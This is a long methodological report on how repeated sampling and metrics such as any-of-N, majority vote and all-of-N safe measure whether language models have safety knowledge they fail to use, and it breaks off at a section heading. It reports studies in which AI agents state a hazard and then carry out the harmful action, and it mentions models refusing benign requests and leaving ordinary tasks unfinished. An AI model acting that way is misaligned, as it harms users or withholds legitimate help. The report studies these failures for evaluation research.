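# What repeated sampling reveals about whether a language model has safety knowledge it fails to use

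## Safety knowledge, sampled answers and the metrics built on them

Large language models write their answers partly by chance, so a model can answer the same request in different ways. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests, but the training is imperfect, and a model may decline a request once and fulfil it the next time. Researchers who evaluate safety therefore often draw many answers to each request and count the safe ones. The count shows how often the model behaves safely, but it is much less clear whether it also shows what the model knows.

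In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 8 answers that complied in full, and 9 that supplied part of what was asked for, with caveats or warnings. If partial help counts as harmful, 17 of the 20 answers were harmful. The 3 refusals are hard to interpret. The model may contain information that marks the request as harmful but rarely decides the answer. The refusals could also be accidents, of the kind expected if the model declined about one request in seven whatever its content.

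"Safety knowledge" here means information in a model that lets it distinguish harmful requests or actions from harmless ones, whether or not its answers use that information.

### Sampling and judging

A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software samples one, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting adjusts the probabilities before the draw. Lowering it concentrates them on the most likely tokens, and raising it spreads them more evenly. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. This should give the same answer every time, but Larsen still saw the label change between runs for 5 to 12% of requests, depending on the model, and attributes this to rounding in the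 graphics processors and noise in the labelling. Evaluators cannot always choose the temperature. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 no longer accepts sampling parameters, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models.

Let p be the probability that one sampled answer to a given prompt is safe under fixed settings. In the opening case, Larsen's 20 answers came from four temperatures with five random seeds each, so 3 in 20 is an average over four values of p. The five greedy answers were probably nearly identical.

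A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, also has to decide which answers are safe. Many judges look for a refusal, but an answer can be safe without declining the request. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, also gives credit for a clarifying question, a request for confirmation or the offer of a harmless alternative. Judges also make mistakes. *SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared four automatic judges with human labels on 272 answers. The best, a classifier called Llama-Guard, agreed with the human labels 88.2% of the time, while a search for refusal phrases agreed 70.2% of the time. The rubric can matter more than the judge's accuracy. In the opening case, counting the 9 partial answers as safe raises the score from 3 in 20 to 12 in 20.

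### What a safe answer may require

For a model to answer safely because it has safety knowledge, it must recognise the harm, that recognition must outweigh the instruction, and the text it produces must be safe. A model can meet some of these conditions and fail others.

A model can recognize a hazard but give it too little weight when deciding what to do, and this is easiest to see where models act as well as talk. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models innocuous instructions in scenes that contained a hazard. In one scene, the model must tip the day's leftovers into a waste beaker, but one leftover is bleach and the beaker holds acid. The settings ranged from chat questions about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm, and each task had ten runs that differed only in the sampling. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before it went ahead. The remaining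 27% are harder to interpret, since a model may register a hazard and write nothing about it.

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, tested agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. In a typical task, the agent books a spa session for a client. One page records that she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and another that the session is in a 40 °C hot tub. General-purpose models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max carried out the harmful action in 17.5 to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. The leading proprietary models did so in at most 3.6% of runs, though some achieved this partly by leaving ordinary tasks unfinished. When the user's instruction included a sentence stating the hazard, the rate for the general-purpose models fell to between 1.1 and 22.0%. Models also flagged the harm when the researchers asked them about the same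 pages, but this doesn't show whether the agents had combined the two facts while they worked or could do so only when asked. The written reasoning partly answers that question, because one DeepSeek model stated the conflict in 81 to 87% of its harmful runs and then confirmed the booking.

Zhou and colleagues paired each task with a benign control, a harmless prompt that closely resembles the harmful one. In the control for this example, the tub is at 32 °C. The general-purpose models completed 91.8 to 99.6% of the controls, so their occasional refusals of the harmful versions did not come from a habit of refusing everything. The opening case has no such control, so its 3 refusals are hard to interpret.

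A model can also produce safe text without recognizing that a request is harmful. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, audited the non-harmful answers of four small models that had to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. Another 51.5% either claimed difficulty with the language or were too generic, confused or incoherent to be useful. A judge that checks only for harmful text passes all of them. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, counts three empty responses as safe refusals. Three responses are trivial in that benchmark, but in a set of 20 sampled answers they would be the only evidence of safety knowledge if the other 17 were harmful.

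### Three kinds of model

A model may lack safety knowledge about a type of harm, have it but seldom use it, or have it and use it reliably. *GrandGuard* (2026), a benchmark of risks to elderly chatbot users, contains apparent examples of each. Models first classified every prompt as safe or unsafe without answering it, and a separate test scored the safety of their answers. GPT-4.1-Mini did poorly on both tests, which suggests it lacks the knowledge, while the Claude Sonnet models did well on both. Many other models flagged a larger share of prompts than they answered safely, as one would expect if they had knowledge they didn't use. *GrandGuard* summarises each model by subtracting its answer score from its classification score, and the result is negative for both GPT-4.1-Mini and the Claude models. Readers therefore need both original scores to distinguish the model that apparently lacks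 the knowledge from those that use it reliably.

Sampled answers alone contain even less information, because p is low both when a model lacks the knowledge and when it hardly ever uses it. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026), the safest of up to 20 candidate continuations under attack prompts still fell below the safety threshold. With a short safety cue added, two candidates were enough to cross it. An evaluator who saw only the uncued samples could easily have concluded that the models lacked the knowledge.

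A model's internal activations provide similar evidence. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B to separate hazardous from benign medical cases. The classifier scored 98.2%, where 50% is chance, while the model's own answers identified 45.1% of the hazards. These percentages measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much knowledge went unused, but the activations evidently contained some information that the model didn't use in its answers.

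### The metrics as functions of p

The most familiar metric built on repeated sampling comes from programming. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model that writes programs. Their pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

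pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In one example problem, a single attempt had a probability p of 0.005 of succeeding, but the formula gives a probability of about 0.39 that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. Over the whole test set, Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. The best temperature also rises with the number of attempts, k. For one model it rose from 0.2 for one attempt to 0.8 for 100, since when attempts are more varied, at least one is more likely to succeed.

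Pass@k is a sensible way to score programs when automatic tests can pick out the one that works. Chen and colleagues describe it as the best of k samples chosen by an oracle that has seen the tests. A chatbot user has no such oracle and usually gets one answer. *CIPHER* (2026), a study of cryptographic code, makes a similar point about security, where one vulnerability is enough to do damage even if the other samples are clean.

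There are three common ways to turn N answers to a prompt into a safety pass or fail. The probability of a pass under each, again assuming the answers are independent, is as follows.

- Any-of-N safe, where one safe answer suffices: 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is pass@k with "safe" in the place of "correct".
- Majority vote, where at least half the answers must be safe: the sum of C(N, j) p^j (1 − p)^(N − j) over every whole number j from N/2 (rounded up) to N, where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of N.
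- All-of-N safe, where a single harmful answer fails the prompt: p^N.

With five answers per prompt the results are:

| p | Any-of-5 safe | Majority vote of 5 | All-of-5 safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

At p = 0.4, the model gives a harmful answer more often than not, but it still passes any-of-5 in 92% of cases. At p = 0.9, it fails all-of-5 about two times in five. As N grows, the probability of passing any-of-N tends to 1 for every p above zero, and the probability of passing all-of-N tends to 0 for every p below one. Under majority vote, the probability of passing tends to 1 if p is above one half and to 0 if p is below it. A prompt with p = 0.1 passes any-of-20 with probability 0.88, so an any-of-N score means little unless N is reported with it.

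Majority vote also needs a rule for ties when N is even. With four answers and p = 0.5, the probability of a pass is 0.69 if a two-two tie counts as safe and 0.31 if it does not. Jiang and colleagues count ties as safe, but ties cannot occur with the five answers they usually use.

For a single prompt, all three metrics are calculated from p and N, so they add no information about the model beyond p. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) makes the same point about pass@k on a single problem. Across many prompts, the averages also depend on how p is spread. Suppose one model always answers safely on half the prompts and never on the rest, while another has p = 0.5 on every prompt. Both have a mean p of 0.5, but the first scores 0.5 on all three metrics, while the second scores 0.97 on any-of-5 and 0.03 on all-of-5. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026)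 accordingly takes a low all-of-k score beside a high any-of-k score as a sign that success depends heavily on chance. That gap shows how variable the behaviour is, but not whether the good outcomes draw on anything the model knows.

### A confusion of names

The metric names in the literature are easy to misread. "Safe@K", in the SafeChain paper by Jiang and colleagues, resembles pass@k, but a prompt passes only if all K answers are safe, whereas pass@k requires just one correct answer. Their majority-vote metric is "ConsSafe@K", and "Safe@1" is the share of safe answers, which estimates p.

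The problem is worse in research on the security of generated code, where the same name has both meanings. In *RealSec-bench* (2026), "Secure@k" is the probability that at least one of k programs is secure. In *SALLM* (2023), "secure@k" requires all k programs to be free of detected vulnerabilities. By the formulas above, a model whose programs are secure 40% of the time would score about 92% at k = 5 under the first definition and about 1% under the second.

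*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") for the probability that all k attempts succeed. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents under attack. The name differs from pass@k by one character, so if the caret is lost in typesetting, this measure of reliability can be mistaken for pass@k.

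### The question

All-of-N safe and majority vote reward a model that is safe most or all of the time. Neither was designed to distinguish between models that fail, and a model that lacks safety knowledge can fail in exactly the same way as one that has it but seldom uses it. Any-of-N safe looks better suited to telling them apart because it treats one correct answer as proof of knowledge, but it would also count every lucky guess as knowledge. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for the opposite purpose, to find questions about facts its models had not learned. It discarded every question that any of three models answered correctly at least once in 11 attempts. This is a cautious filter, because a lucky guess only removes a question from the set.

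The model refused the opening request in 3 of 20 samples, so the request passes any-of-20 safe but fails majority vote and all-of-20 safe. These results would be the same whether the refusals came from knowledge or from accident. The rest of this report examines which of these metrics, if any, can distinguish missing knowledge from unused knowledge, and what other evidence would be needed to do so.

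## Competence and performance: when a failure is not a lack of knowledge

Linguists faced a similar problem with people. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. Performance depends partly on competence, but also on memory, attention, distraction and error, so what people say is an imperfect guide to what they know.

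*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim" but made a slip. Someone who speaks only English and cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin, however, lacks the knowledge. Psychologists tell the two kinds of failure apart by finding whatever might be holding the subject back, removing it, and testing again.

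Infants drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they did expect unsupported things to fall. Working around a physical limitation can also provide evidence that competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax, and Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

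Firestone wants the same care when comparing people and machines. Some image-recognition systems, which must choose from a fixed list of labels, label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". When experimenters gave people the same patterns and a similarly restricted choice, the people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict, even though the machines' answers look like very unhuman mistakes.

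Performance can be good without competence or poor despite it, which psychologists call a double dissociation. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) illustrates this with one student who passes a test by cheating, without knowing the material, and another who knows the material but is too anxious to pass. A model that refuses every request containing the word "kill", including a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, resembles the student who cheats. The models in *SayDo* that flagged a hazard and then went ahead are closer to the anxious student. The first kind of model is likely to pass under any-of-N safe, and the second is likely to fail under all-of-N safe.

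Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models apply the distinction almost entirely in one direction. These researchers question whether a success reflects real competence, but assume that a failure shows a lack of it. Their likely motive is a reasonable wish not to treat machines as people. Safety researchers have a further motive, because a harmful answer does the same damage whatever the model knew. That is a good reason to judge a product by its failures, but it doesn't affect what those failures show about the model's knowledge.

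### Competence as probability over strings

A language model's next-word probabilities together give a probability to every string of words. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, suggest that if the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models at all, competence lies in these probabilities and performance in what the model does when prompted. For the fragment "The keys to the cabinet", an evaluator can read off the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word, or can ask the model which word should come next. Asking tests both whether the probabilities favour the right verb and whether the model can report this, so a wrong answer may reflect only a failure to report.

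Hu and Levy compared reading a model's probabilities directly with asking it questions, using six models from the GPT-3 period. Reading the probabilities nearly always did at least as well as asking questions, and the two methods agreed less as the questions moved further from plain word prediction. The gap may be smaller in current models, but the argument that a question tests two things doesn't depend on how large the gap is.

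On this view, the 20 answers from the model that refused a harmful request 3 times in 20 are, oddly, both performance and evidence about competence. They count as performance because they are responses to a prompt. But they are also draws from the model's probability distribution over strings, so counting the refusals gives a rough estimate of the kind of quantity in which Hu and Levy locate competence.

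Most of their experiments on grammar compare probabilities in pairs, which suggests a solution. The model passes if it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a matched ungrammatical one, even if both are improbable. The equivalent for safety is to compare the probability of a refusal after the harmful request with its probability after a benign control. Suppose the model refuses the harmful request with probability 0.15 and the control with probability 0.01. Then the distribution distinguishes the two, and the low refusal rate for the harmful request is not a sign of weak knowledge. If the model refuses both with probability 0.15, its refusals contain no information about harm.

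The linguist Roni Katzir, whom Hu and Levy quote, rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. As they understand him, a model's weights and the preceding text fully determine its next-word probabilities, and the model computes them every time it runs. A person who stumbles over a sentence can try again, but for a language model "further time and resources are of no use". If he is right, a model cannot have knowledge that it fails to use. A refusal probability of 0.15 is then its full competence on this request, and the low probability means its knowledge is weak.

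Katzir's 2023 remark about time and resources no longer holds up well. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer do better on hard mathematics and science problems when they can write more. Katzir could reply that the extra text changes the input, making the longer run a new test rather than a second attempt at the old one, but by that standard a model's competence would change whenever someone reworded the question, and few people would call anything so unstable knowledge.

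### Competence behind auxiliary factors

Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how well a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They call anything that lowers performance but isn't part of the competence an auxiliary factor, and describe three kinds in language models.

The first is an irrelevant demand in the task. In one study, people outperformed language models at matching subjects to verbs in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

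The second is a limit on computation. Huginn-0125, an experimental model, can pass its internal state through the same layers many times before it writes a word. Millière and Rathkopf use a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, then had to get larger jars because the "____" were too big. After a few passes the model favours "jars" for the blank, and after more passes it favours "glow sticks", the correct answer. This is hard for Katzir to explain, because only the amount of computation changes while the weights and the text stay the same.

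The third is interference between mechanisms. Small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) can learn a general method for solving the problem but still do badly on new examples, because answers they memorised earlier interfere with it. Their scores on new examples rise once further training removes the memorised answers.

If the model that refuses 3 times in 20 does have safety knowledge, interference is the most natural explanation for its 17 harmful answers. One mechanism may detect that the request is harmful, but another, which produces helpful answers to any request, usually overrides it. The harmful answers would then result from a limit on performance. The *SEAM* agent that stated the conflict and then confirmed the booking behaved this way.

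Whether following instructions is an auxiliary factor here depends on which competence is being tested. Millière and Rathkopf count a cause of failure as auxiliary if it lies outside the parts of the system that explain its successes. The tendency to be helpful lies outside the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so the 17 answers are compatible with full competence at that task. But responding safely includes weighing the harm against the user's instruction, and a model that nearly always gets the balance wrong is not competent at it. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether it failed for lack of competence. Safety knowledge, as defined earlier, is competence at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

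The 3 refusals need the same scrutiny as the 17 failures. Millière and Rathkopf regard both successes and failures as evidence, which later findings can overturn.

### Capability as what a model would do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from the ordinary idea that people can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. They propose that a model is able to do X if, under at least some conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries". The conditions include the prompt's wording, the temperature and the sampling method. A model "tries" to do X, in their sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. This does not attribute will or intention to the model.

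Their behavioural test for this is that the output should change when something relevant to the task changes, and stay the same when only something irrelevant changes. Asked for 23 + 34, a model that is really adding will change its answer if the 23 becomes 24, and keep it if the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", the model gives the right answer, but it is only repeating a number and will give the same answer for 24 + 34.

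The condition about trying excludes coincidental successes. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who reliably separates Ming vases from forgeries, but only because he sorts them by wear and the forgeries in his collection happen to be the worn ones. They also imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM could produce any text, including a well-worded refusal, yet it has almost no abilities. With enough attempts, it would pass any-of-N safe on every prompt.

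One proposal for evaluating a capability is to ask a model many different questions under several sets of conditions and discard every output that was not an attempt to answer. Under this proposal, the model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining attempts under at least one set of conditions, and lacks it otherwise.

How to interpret the 3 refusals depends on the choice of X. If X is refusing harmful requests, the evaluator discards the 17 other answers because they are better explained as attempts to help the user. The model has then succeeded in all 3 of its attempts. Almost any model would pass this test, because trying to refuse is hardly different from refusing.

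It is more useful to let X be telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The 17 answers are again poor evidence, since the user asked for instructions, not a verdict on the request. The 3 refusals count as attempts only if the model would answer a benign control and would still refuse after a harmless rewording. But a model that refuses with probability 0.15 will usually fail to repeat a refusal even when the prompt is unchanged, so few single refusals would pass the rewording test. An evaluator would have to compare refusal rates over many draws, or use greedy decoding.

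Repeated sampling also gives only limited evidence of capability by Harding and Sharadin's standard, because they require success across a range of questions and 20 answers to one request cover only one. They would call the rate of 3 in 20 a propensity, meaning how often the model attempts something. They recommend that evaluators report propensities where these matter, but separately from capability.

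### Whether refusing is knowledge at all

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, as a glass tends to break when it falls. Refusing a request 15% of the time is a disposition, which may or may not depend on knowledge.

One argument for distinguishing competence from performance is based on how developers get models to refuse requests. They commonly train a model on human preferences between its answers, so that it becomes less likely to produce hate speech or instructions for weapons. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training changes what the model attempts and leaves most of its abilities intact. It makes comparatively few changes to the weights, and a little further training or a well-chosen prompt can undo it. If so, training can change how often a model refuses without changing what it knows about harm.

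*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives a more exact account of what might underlie a disposition. An internal state represents a feature of the world if it carries information about that feature, the system can use the information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Robust behaviour need not be successful. For example, someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost because of what is on the map.

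A model could likewise represent the harm in a request and do something other than refuse. The warnings in the 9 partial answers may be an example. If such warnings appear after harmful requests but not after benign controls, they depend on the harm as much as a refusal would, and 12 of the 20 answers show some sign that the model represents the harm. Without a control, the warnings could also be a habit of style, and an evaluator who counts only refusals can't tell which.

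The opposite view, that safety knowledge is a kind of know-how, has some merit. We would not say that a surgeon who can recite the rules of hygiene but rarely washes her hands knows how to operate safely. On this view, a refusal rate of 3 in 20 is direct evidence of poor knowledge, because knowing how to be safe is largely a matter of being safe. Yetman's conditions give the view a little support, since information that never influences behaviour does not meet them. But Yetman offers them as sufficient, not necessary, for representation, and leaves open whether representations amount to knowledge. The know-how view also makes it impossible by definition for a model to have safety knowledge it seldom uses, when evaluators set out to test whether models have such knowledge.

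### The objection that competence explains nothing

Sceptics object more generally that if every failure can be attributed to performance, no observation could show that a competence is absent, and a claim that no observation could refute explains nothing. Suppose a model refuses 3 times in 20, and a defender of its competence blames the other 17 answers on interference from its tendency to help. If the model had never refused, the defender could have blamed stronger interference, whether it had answered 20 times or 20,000.

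The sceptics have good reason to object if each disappointing result moves the search for competence one level deeper, and the history of the debate gives their complaint some force. Hu and Levy located competence in a model's string probabilities rather than its prompted answers. He, Nie and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* that string probabilities are also performance and that competence lies deeper, in the model's internal activations. On syntax, a classifier they trained on the activations scored 97%, while the models scored 56.1% when asked to choose the better of two sentences. Part of that gap may arise because the classifier learned from labelled examples, while the models had to answer unaided.

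In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe the sceptics' usual argument. A model with a given capability should perform robustly on every task for which that capability suffices. If a model fails at one of these tasks, we should be less confident that it has the capability, because the capability no longer best explains its successes elsewhere. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this conclusion follows only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having the capability.

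That reply is stronger when its explanation of the failure can be tested. Language models have often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", and the standard explanation is that the software may split the word into pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry" before the model receives it, so the model has no direct access to the letters. Anyone can check the split by looking at the pieces. In a dispute over analogies, models that could complete letter patterns in the normal alphabet did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. The models' defenders replied that the scrambled version requires counting, which models do poorly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. This explanation can also be tested, because a model with the tool should recover, and the explanation is wrong if it doesn't.

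The excuse failed for Nim, and Firestone describes a similar case for machines. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. People needed six examples to learn one version of the task, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone considered the obvious excuses, including human eyesight, a restricted choice of answers and a task designed to suit people, and found that none applied. He concluded that the difference was probably deep, but allowed that a fairer test might show otherwise. These networks date from 2018 and are no guide to current systems, but Firestone's conclusion shows that people who accept the distinction between competence and performance do sometimes decide that a competence is missing.

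So the objection succeeds against someone who blames interference, unless they name the interfering factor and predict how the model will behave when an evaluator removes it.

### What would show that the knowledge is absent

For Katzir, the harmful answers are enough to judge a model's safety knowledge. If behaviour directly reflects competence, a model that refuses a harmful request 3 times in 20 has little safety knowledge about it, and one that never refuses has none. The other readings all require evidence that 20 answers to one request cannot provide.

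On Hu and Levy's view, an evaluator would pair many harmful requests with benign controls and compare the probability of a refusal after each one. The model might express the knowledge without refusing, so the evaluator should also compare the probabilities of a statement that the request is dangerous. If the harmful request gives the higher probability in only about half the pairs, as expected by chance, the evaluator should conclude, on this view, that the knowledge is absent. The test works best with direct access to the model's probabilities, which developers often withhold. Sampling can estimate these probabilities, but 3 refusals in 20 samples for a harmful request against 1 in 20 for its control would be weak evidence of a difference.

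Millière and Rathkopf would first want the evaluator to remove the suspected auxiliary factors, for instance by simplifying the task or allowing the model more computation. They also recommend looking inside the model, as the most direct way to detect such factors. If the model still fails, and inspection finds no mechanism that separates harmful from harmless requests but is overridden by another, they would have no grounds left for attributing the competence to the model. Finding a signal of harmfulness in the activations would not be enough to show that the model has the competence because, as they point out, researchers can extract a signal that has little effect on what the network does.

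Harding and Sharadin's test requires a task in which the model attempts to classify requests, such as being asked directly whether each one is harmful. The evaluator would vary the requests and the wording, and check that the verdicts depend on the content, not the phrasing. If the model makes genuine attempts under many conditions and is reliable under none, it lacks the capability. A model that answers "harmful" to everything has made no attempt in their sense, so its errors on the benign controls would not show that it lacks the capability. For a model that rarely attempts the task, they suggest judging success by its internal states instead of its answers.

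## Estimating the metrics: bias, dependent samples and judge errors

An evaluator never observes p, the probability of a safe answer, which we have so far treated as known. The evaluator has only n answers to a prompt, c of which a judge marked as safe, and must estimate any-of-N safe or all-of-N safe from those two numbers. The obvious method, substituting c/n for p, is wrong on average even if the answers are independent and the judge makes no mistakes. In practice, some answers may be near-copies of others, and judges do make mistakes, which matter more as N grows.

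### Counting groups of answers

The simplest method is to draw exactly N answers per prompt and record whether any is safe. This is right on average, but each prompt yields only a yes or a no, and Chen and colleagues object that the result can vary a great deal between runs. They instead draw n answers, with n at least as large as N, and calculate how often a random group of N of them would contain a safe answer.

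There are C(n, N) ways to choose N different answers from n. A group contains no safe answer only if all its members come from the n − c unsafe ones, which is true of C(n − c, N) groups. The estimate is the share of groups with at least one safe answer:

any-of-N safe: 1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N).

If there are fewer than N unsafe answers, every group contains a safe one and the estimate is 1. With ten answers, one of them safe, and N = 5, half of the 252 possible groups leave out the safe answer, so the estimate is 0.50.

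An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. This one is unbiased because each group consists of N different answers and is therefore a fair trial of N independent attempts. It lacks a safe answer with probability (1 − p)^N, and averaging over the groups leaves that expectation unchanged, even though the groups overlap. Chen and colleagues prove the same thing by algebra. The count c follows a binomial distribution, so the expected share of groups with no safe answer is the sum, over every possible count i, of

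[C(n − i, N) / C(n, N)] × C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i).

The three binomial coefficients simplify to C(n − N, i). Taking (1 − p)^N outside the sum leaves the probabilities of every possible count in n − N draws, which add up to 1.

For all-of-N safe, the evaluator counts the groups that contain only safe answers:

all-of-N safe: C(c, N) / C(n, N).

Yao and colleagues gave this estimator when they introduced pass^k. With nine safe answers out of ten and N = 5, the estimate is again 0.50. The same counting works for majority vote. If four answers out of ten are safe, 66 of the 252 groups of five have a safe majority, so the estimate is 0.26.

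The coefficients soon become too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. Chen and colleagues drew 200 answers per problem for values of k up to 100, and C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10^58. Their published code avoids the problem by computing the ratio C(n − c, N) / C(n, N) as the product of (1 − N/i) for every i from n − c + 1 to n.

### Why plug-in estimates are biased

Substituting c/n for p in the formulas for the metrics gives biased estimates. These plug-in estimates are 1 − (1 − c/n)^N for any-of-N safe and (c/n)^N for all-of-N safe. With n = 10 and N = 5, one safe answer gives a plug-in any-of-5 of 0.41, and nine safe answers give a plug-in all-of-5 of 0.59. The unbiased estimate is 0.50 in both cases.

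Using the plug-in formula is the same as drawing N answers with replacement, so the same answer can appear in a group more than once. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that reusing a recorded result is not equivalent to obtaining a new one.

A single count does not show which estimator is better. If p really is 0.1, the plug-in figure of 0.41 for one safe answer in ten is exactly right and the unbiased figure is too high. The bias appears only over all the counts that p = 0.1 can produce:

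| Safe answers in 10 | Probability if p = 0.1 | Plug-in any-of-5 | Unbiased any-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 4 or more | 0.01 | 0.92 or more | 0.98 or more |
| Average | | 0.35 | 0.41 |

Both estimators give 0 in the 35% of cases with no safe answer. In the other cases, the unbiased estimator's values are high enough to offset these zeros. The plug-in estimator's values are not, so the plug-in estimate is too low on average.

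Jensen's inequality shows that this happens whenever N is at least 2 and p is strictly between 0 and 1. For a convex function, whose graph curves upwards, the average of the function's values is at least as large as the function of the average. The function x^N is convex between 0 and 1 when N is at least 2. The observed rate c/n equals p on average but varies around it, so (c/n)^N is larger than p^N on average, and plug-in all-of-N is too high. The share of unsafe answers, 1 − c/n, varies in the same way, so (1 − c/n)^N is also too high on average, and plug-in any-of-N, which subtracts it from 1, is too low.

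Attack success within N is one minus all-of-N safe, so plug-in estimates understate it. If p = 0.9, an attacker with five attempts gets a harmful answer 41% of the time, but plug-in estimates from ten answers average 35%. Drawing more answers shrinks this gap slowly, and Chen and colleagues found that it had not fully closed even when n was more than five times k. If two laboratories test the same model with plug-in estimates, the one that draws more answers will therefore tend to report a higher attack success rate.

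Evaluators should also estimate the metric for each prompt before averaging over prompts. If they pool all the answers first, the bias from Jensen's inequality runs in the other direction and makes any-of-N too high. The model from the earlier example, which always answers safely on half the prompts and never on the rest, would score 0.97 on any-of-5 instead of 0.5.

### Single estimates and counts of zero

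An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth. In the table above, the true value is 0.41, and the closest that the unbiased estimator can come to it is 0.50. Milletarì and Kundu derive its exact variance from the overlap between groups, because two groups that share answers tend to succeed or fail together. For all-of-N safe, the variance is the sum, over r from 1 to N, of

[C(N, r) C(n − N, N − r) / C(n, N)] × (p^(2N − r) − p^(2N)),

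where the first factor is the probability that two random groups share exactly r answers. Replacing p by 1 − p gives the variance for any-of-N. At p = 0.1 and N = 5, the standard deviation is 0.49 with five answers, 0.33 with ten and 0.23 with twenty.

With n = N there is only one group, so the estimate for a prompt is either 0 or 1. n should therefore be larger than N, preferably several times larger. Aleksandrov and colleagues ran each of their agent security tasks five times and reported pass^k for k up to 5. At k = 5, a task with four successes in five runs scores 0, the same as a task with none. The average over many tasks is still unbiased, but the score for any one task means little. If n is smaller than N, there are no groups to count, and an evaluator has to make further assumptions to extrapolate.

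If none of the n answers is safe, the unbiased estimate of any-of-N is 0 for every N up to n. Its estimated standard error is also 0 if the evaluator substitutes c/n for p in the variance formula, which makes the estimate look certain. Milletarì and Kundu warn that neither zero shows that p is zero.

What a count of zero does provide is an upper limit. A prompt with safe-answer probability p yields no safe answers in n draws with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest value compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

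p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If none of 20 answers is safe, p could therefore still be as high as 14%, and if none of 1,000 is safe, it could still be about 0.3%. At p = 14%, the same prompt would pass any-of-20 in about 95% of repeated tests. Likewise, if all 20 answers are safe, the model could still give a harmful answer as often as about one time in seven.

The problem grows when evaluators pick out the prompts with no safe answers. A prompt with p = 0.1 has about a 12% chance of producing no safe answers in 20 draws. Out of 100 such prompts, around 12 would be listed as requests the model "never" refuses, even though it refuses each of them 10% of the time.

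Small counts above zero are also imprecise. Three safe answers in 20 independent draws are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any p from about 3% to 38%. The range should be even wider for the request that the model refused 3 times in 20 in Larsen's study, because five of the 20 answers were greedy and probably near-copies of each other.

### Answers that are copies of one another

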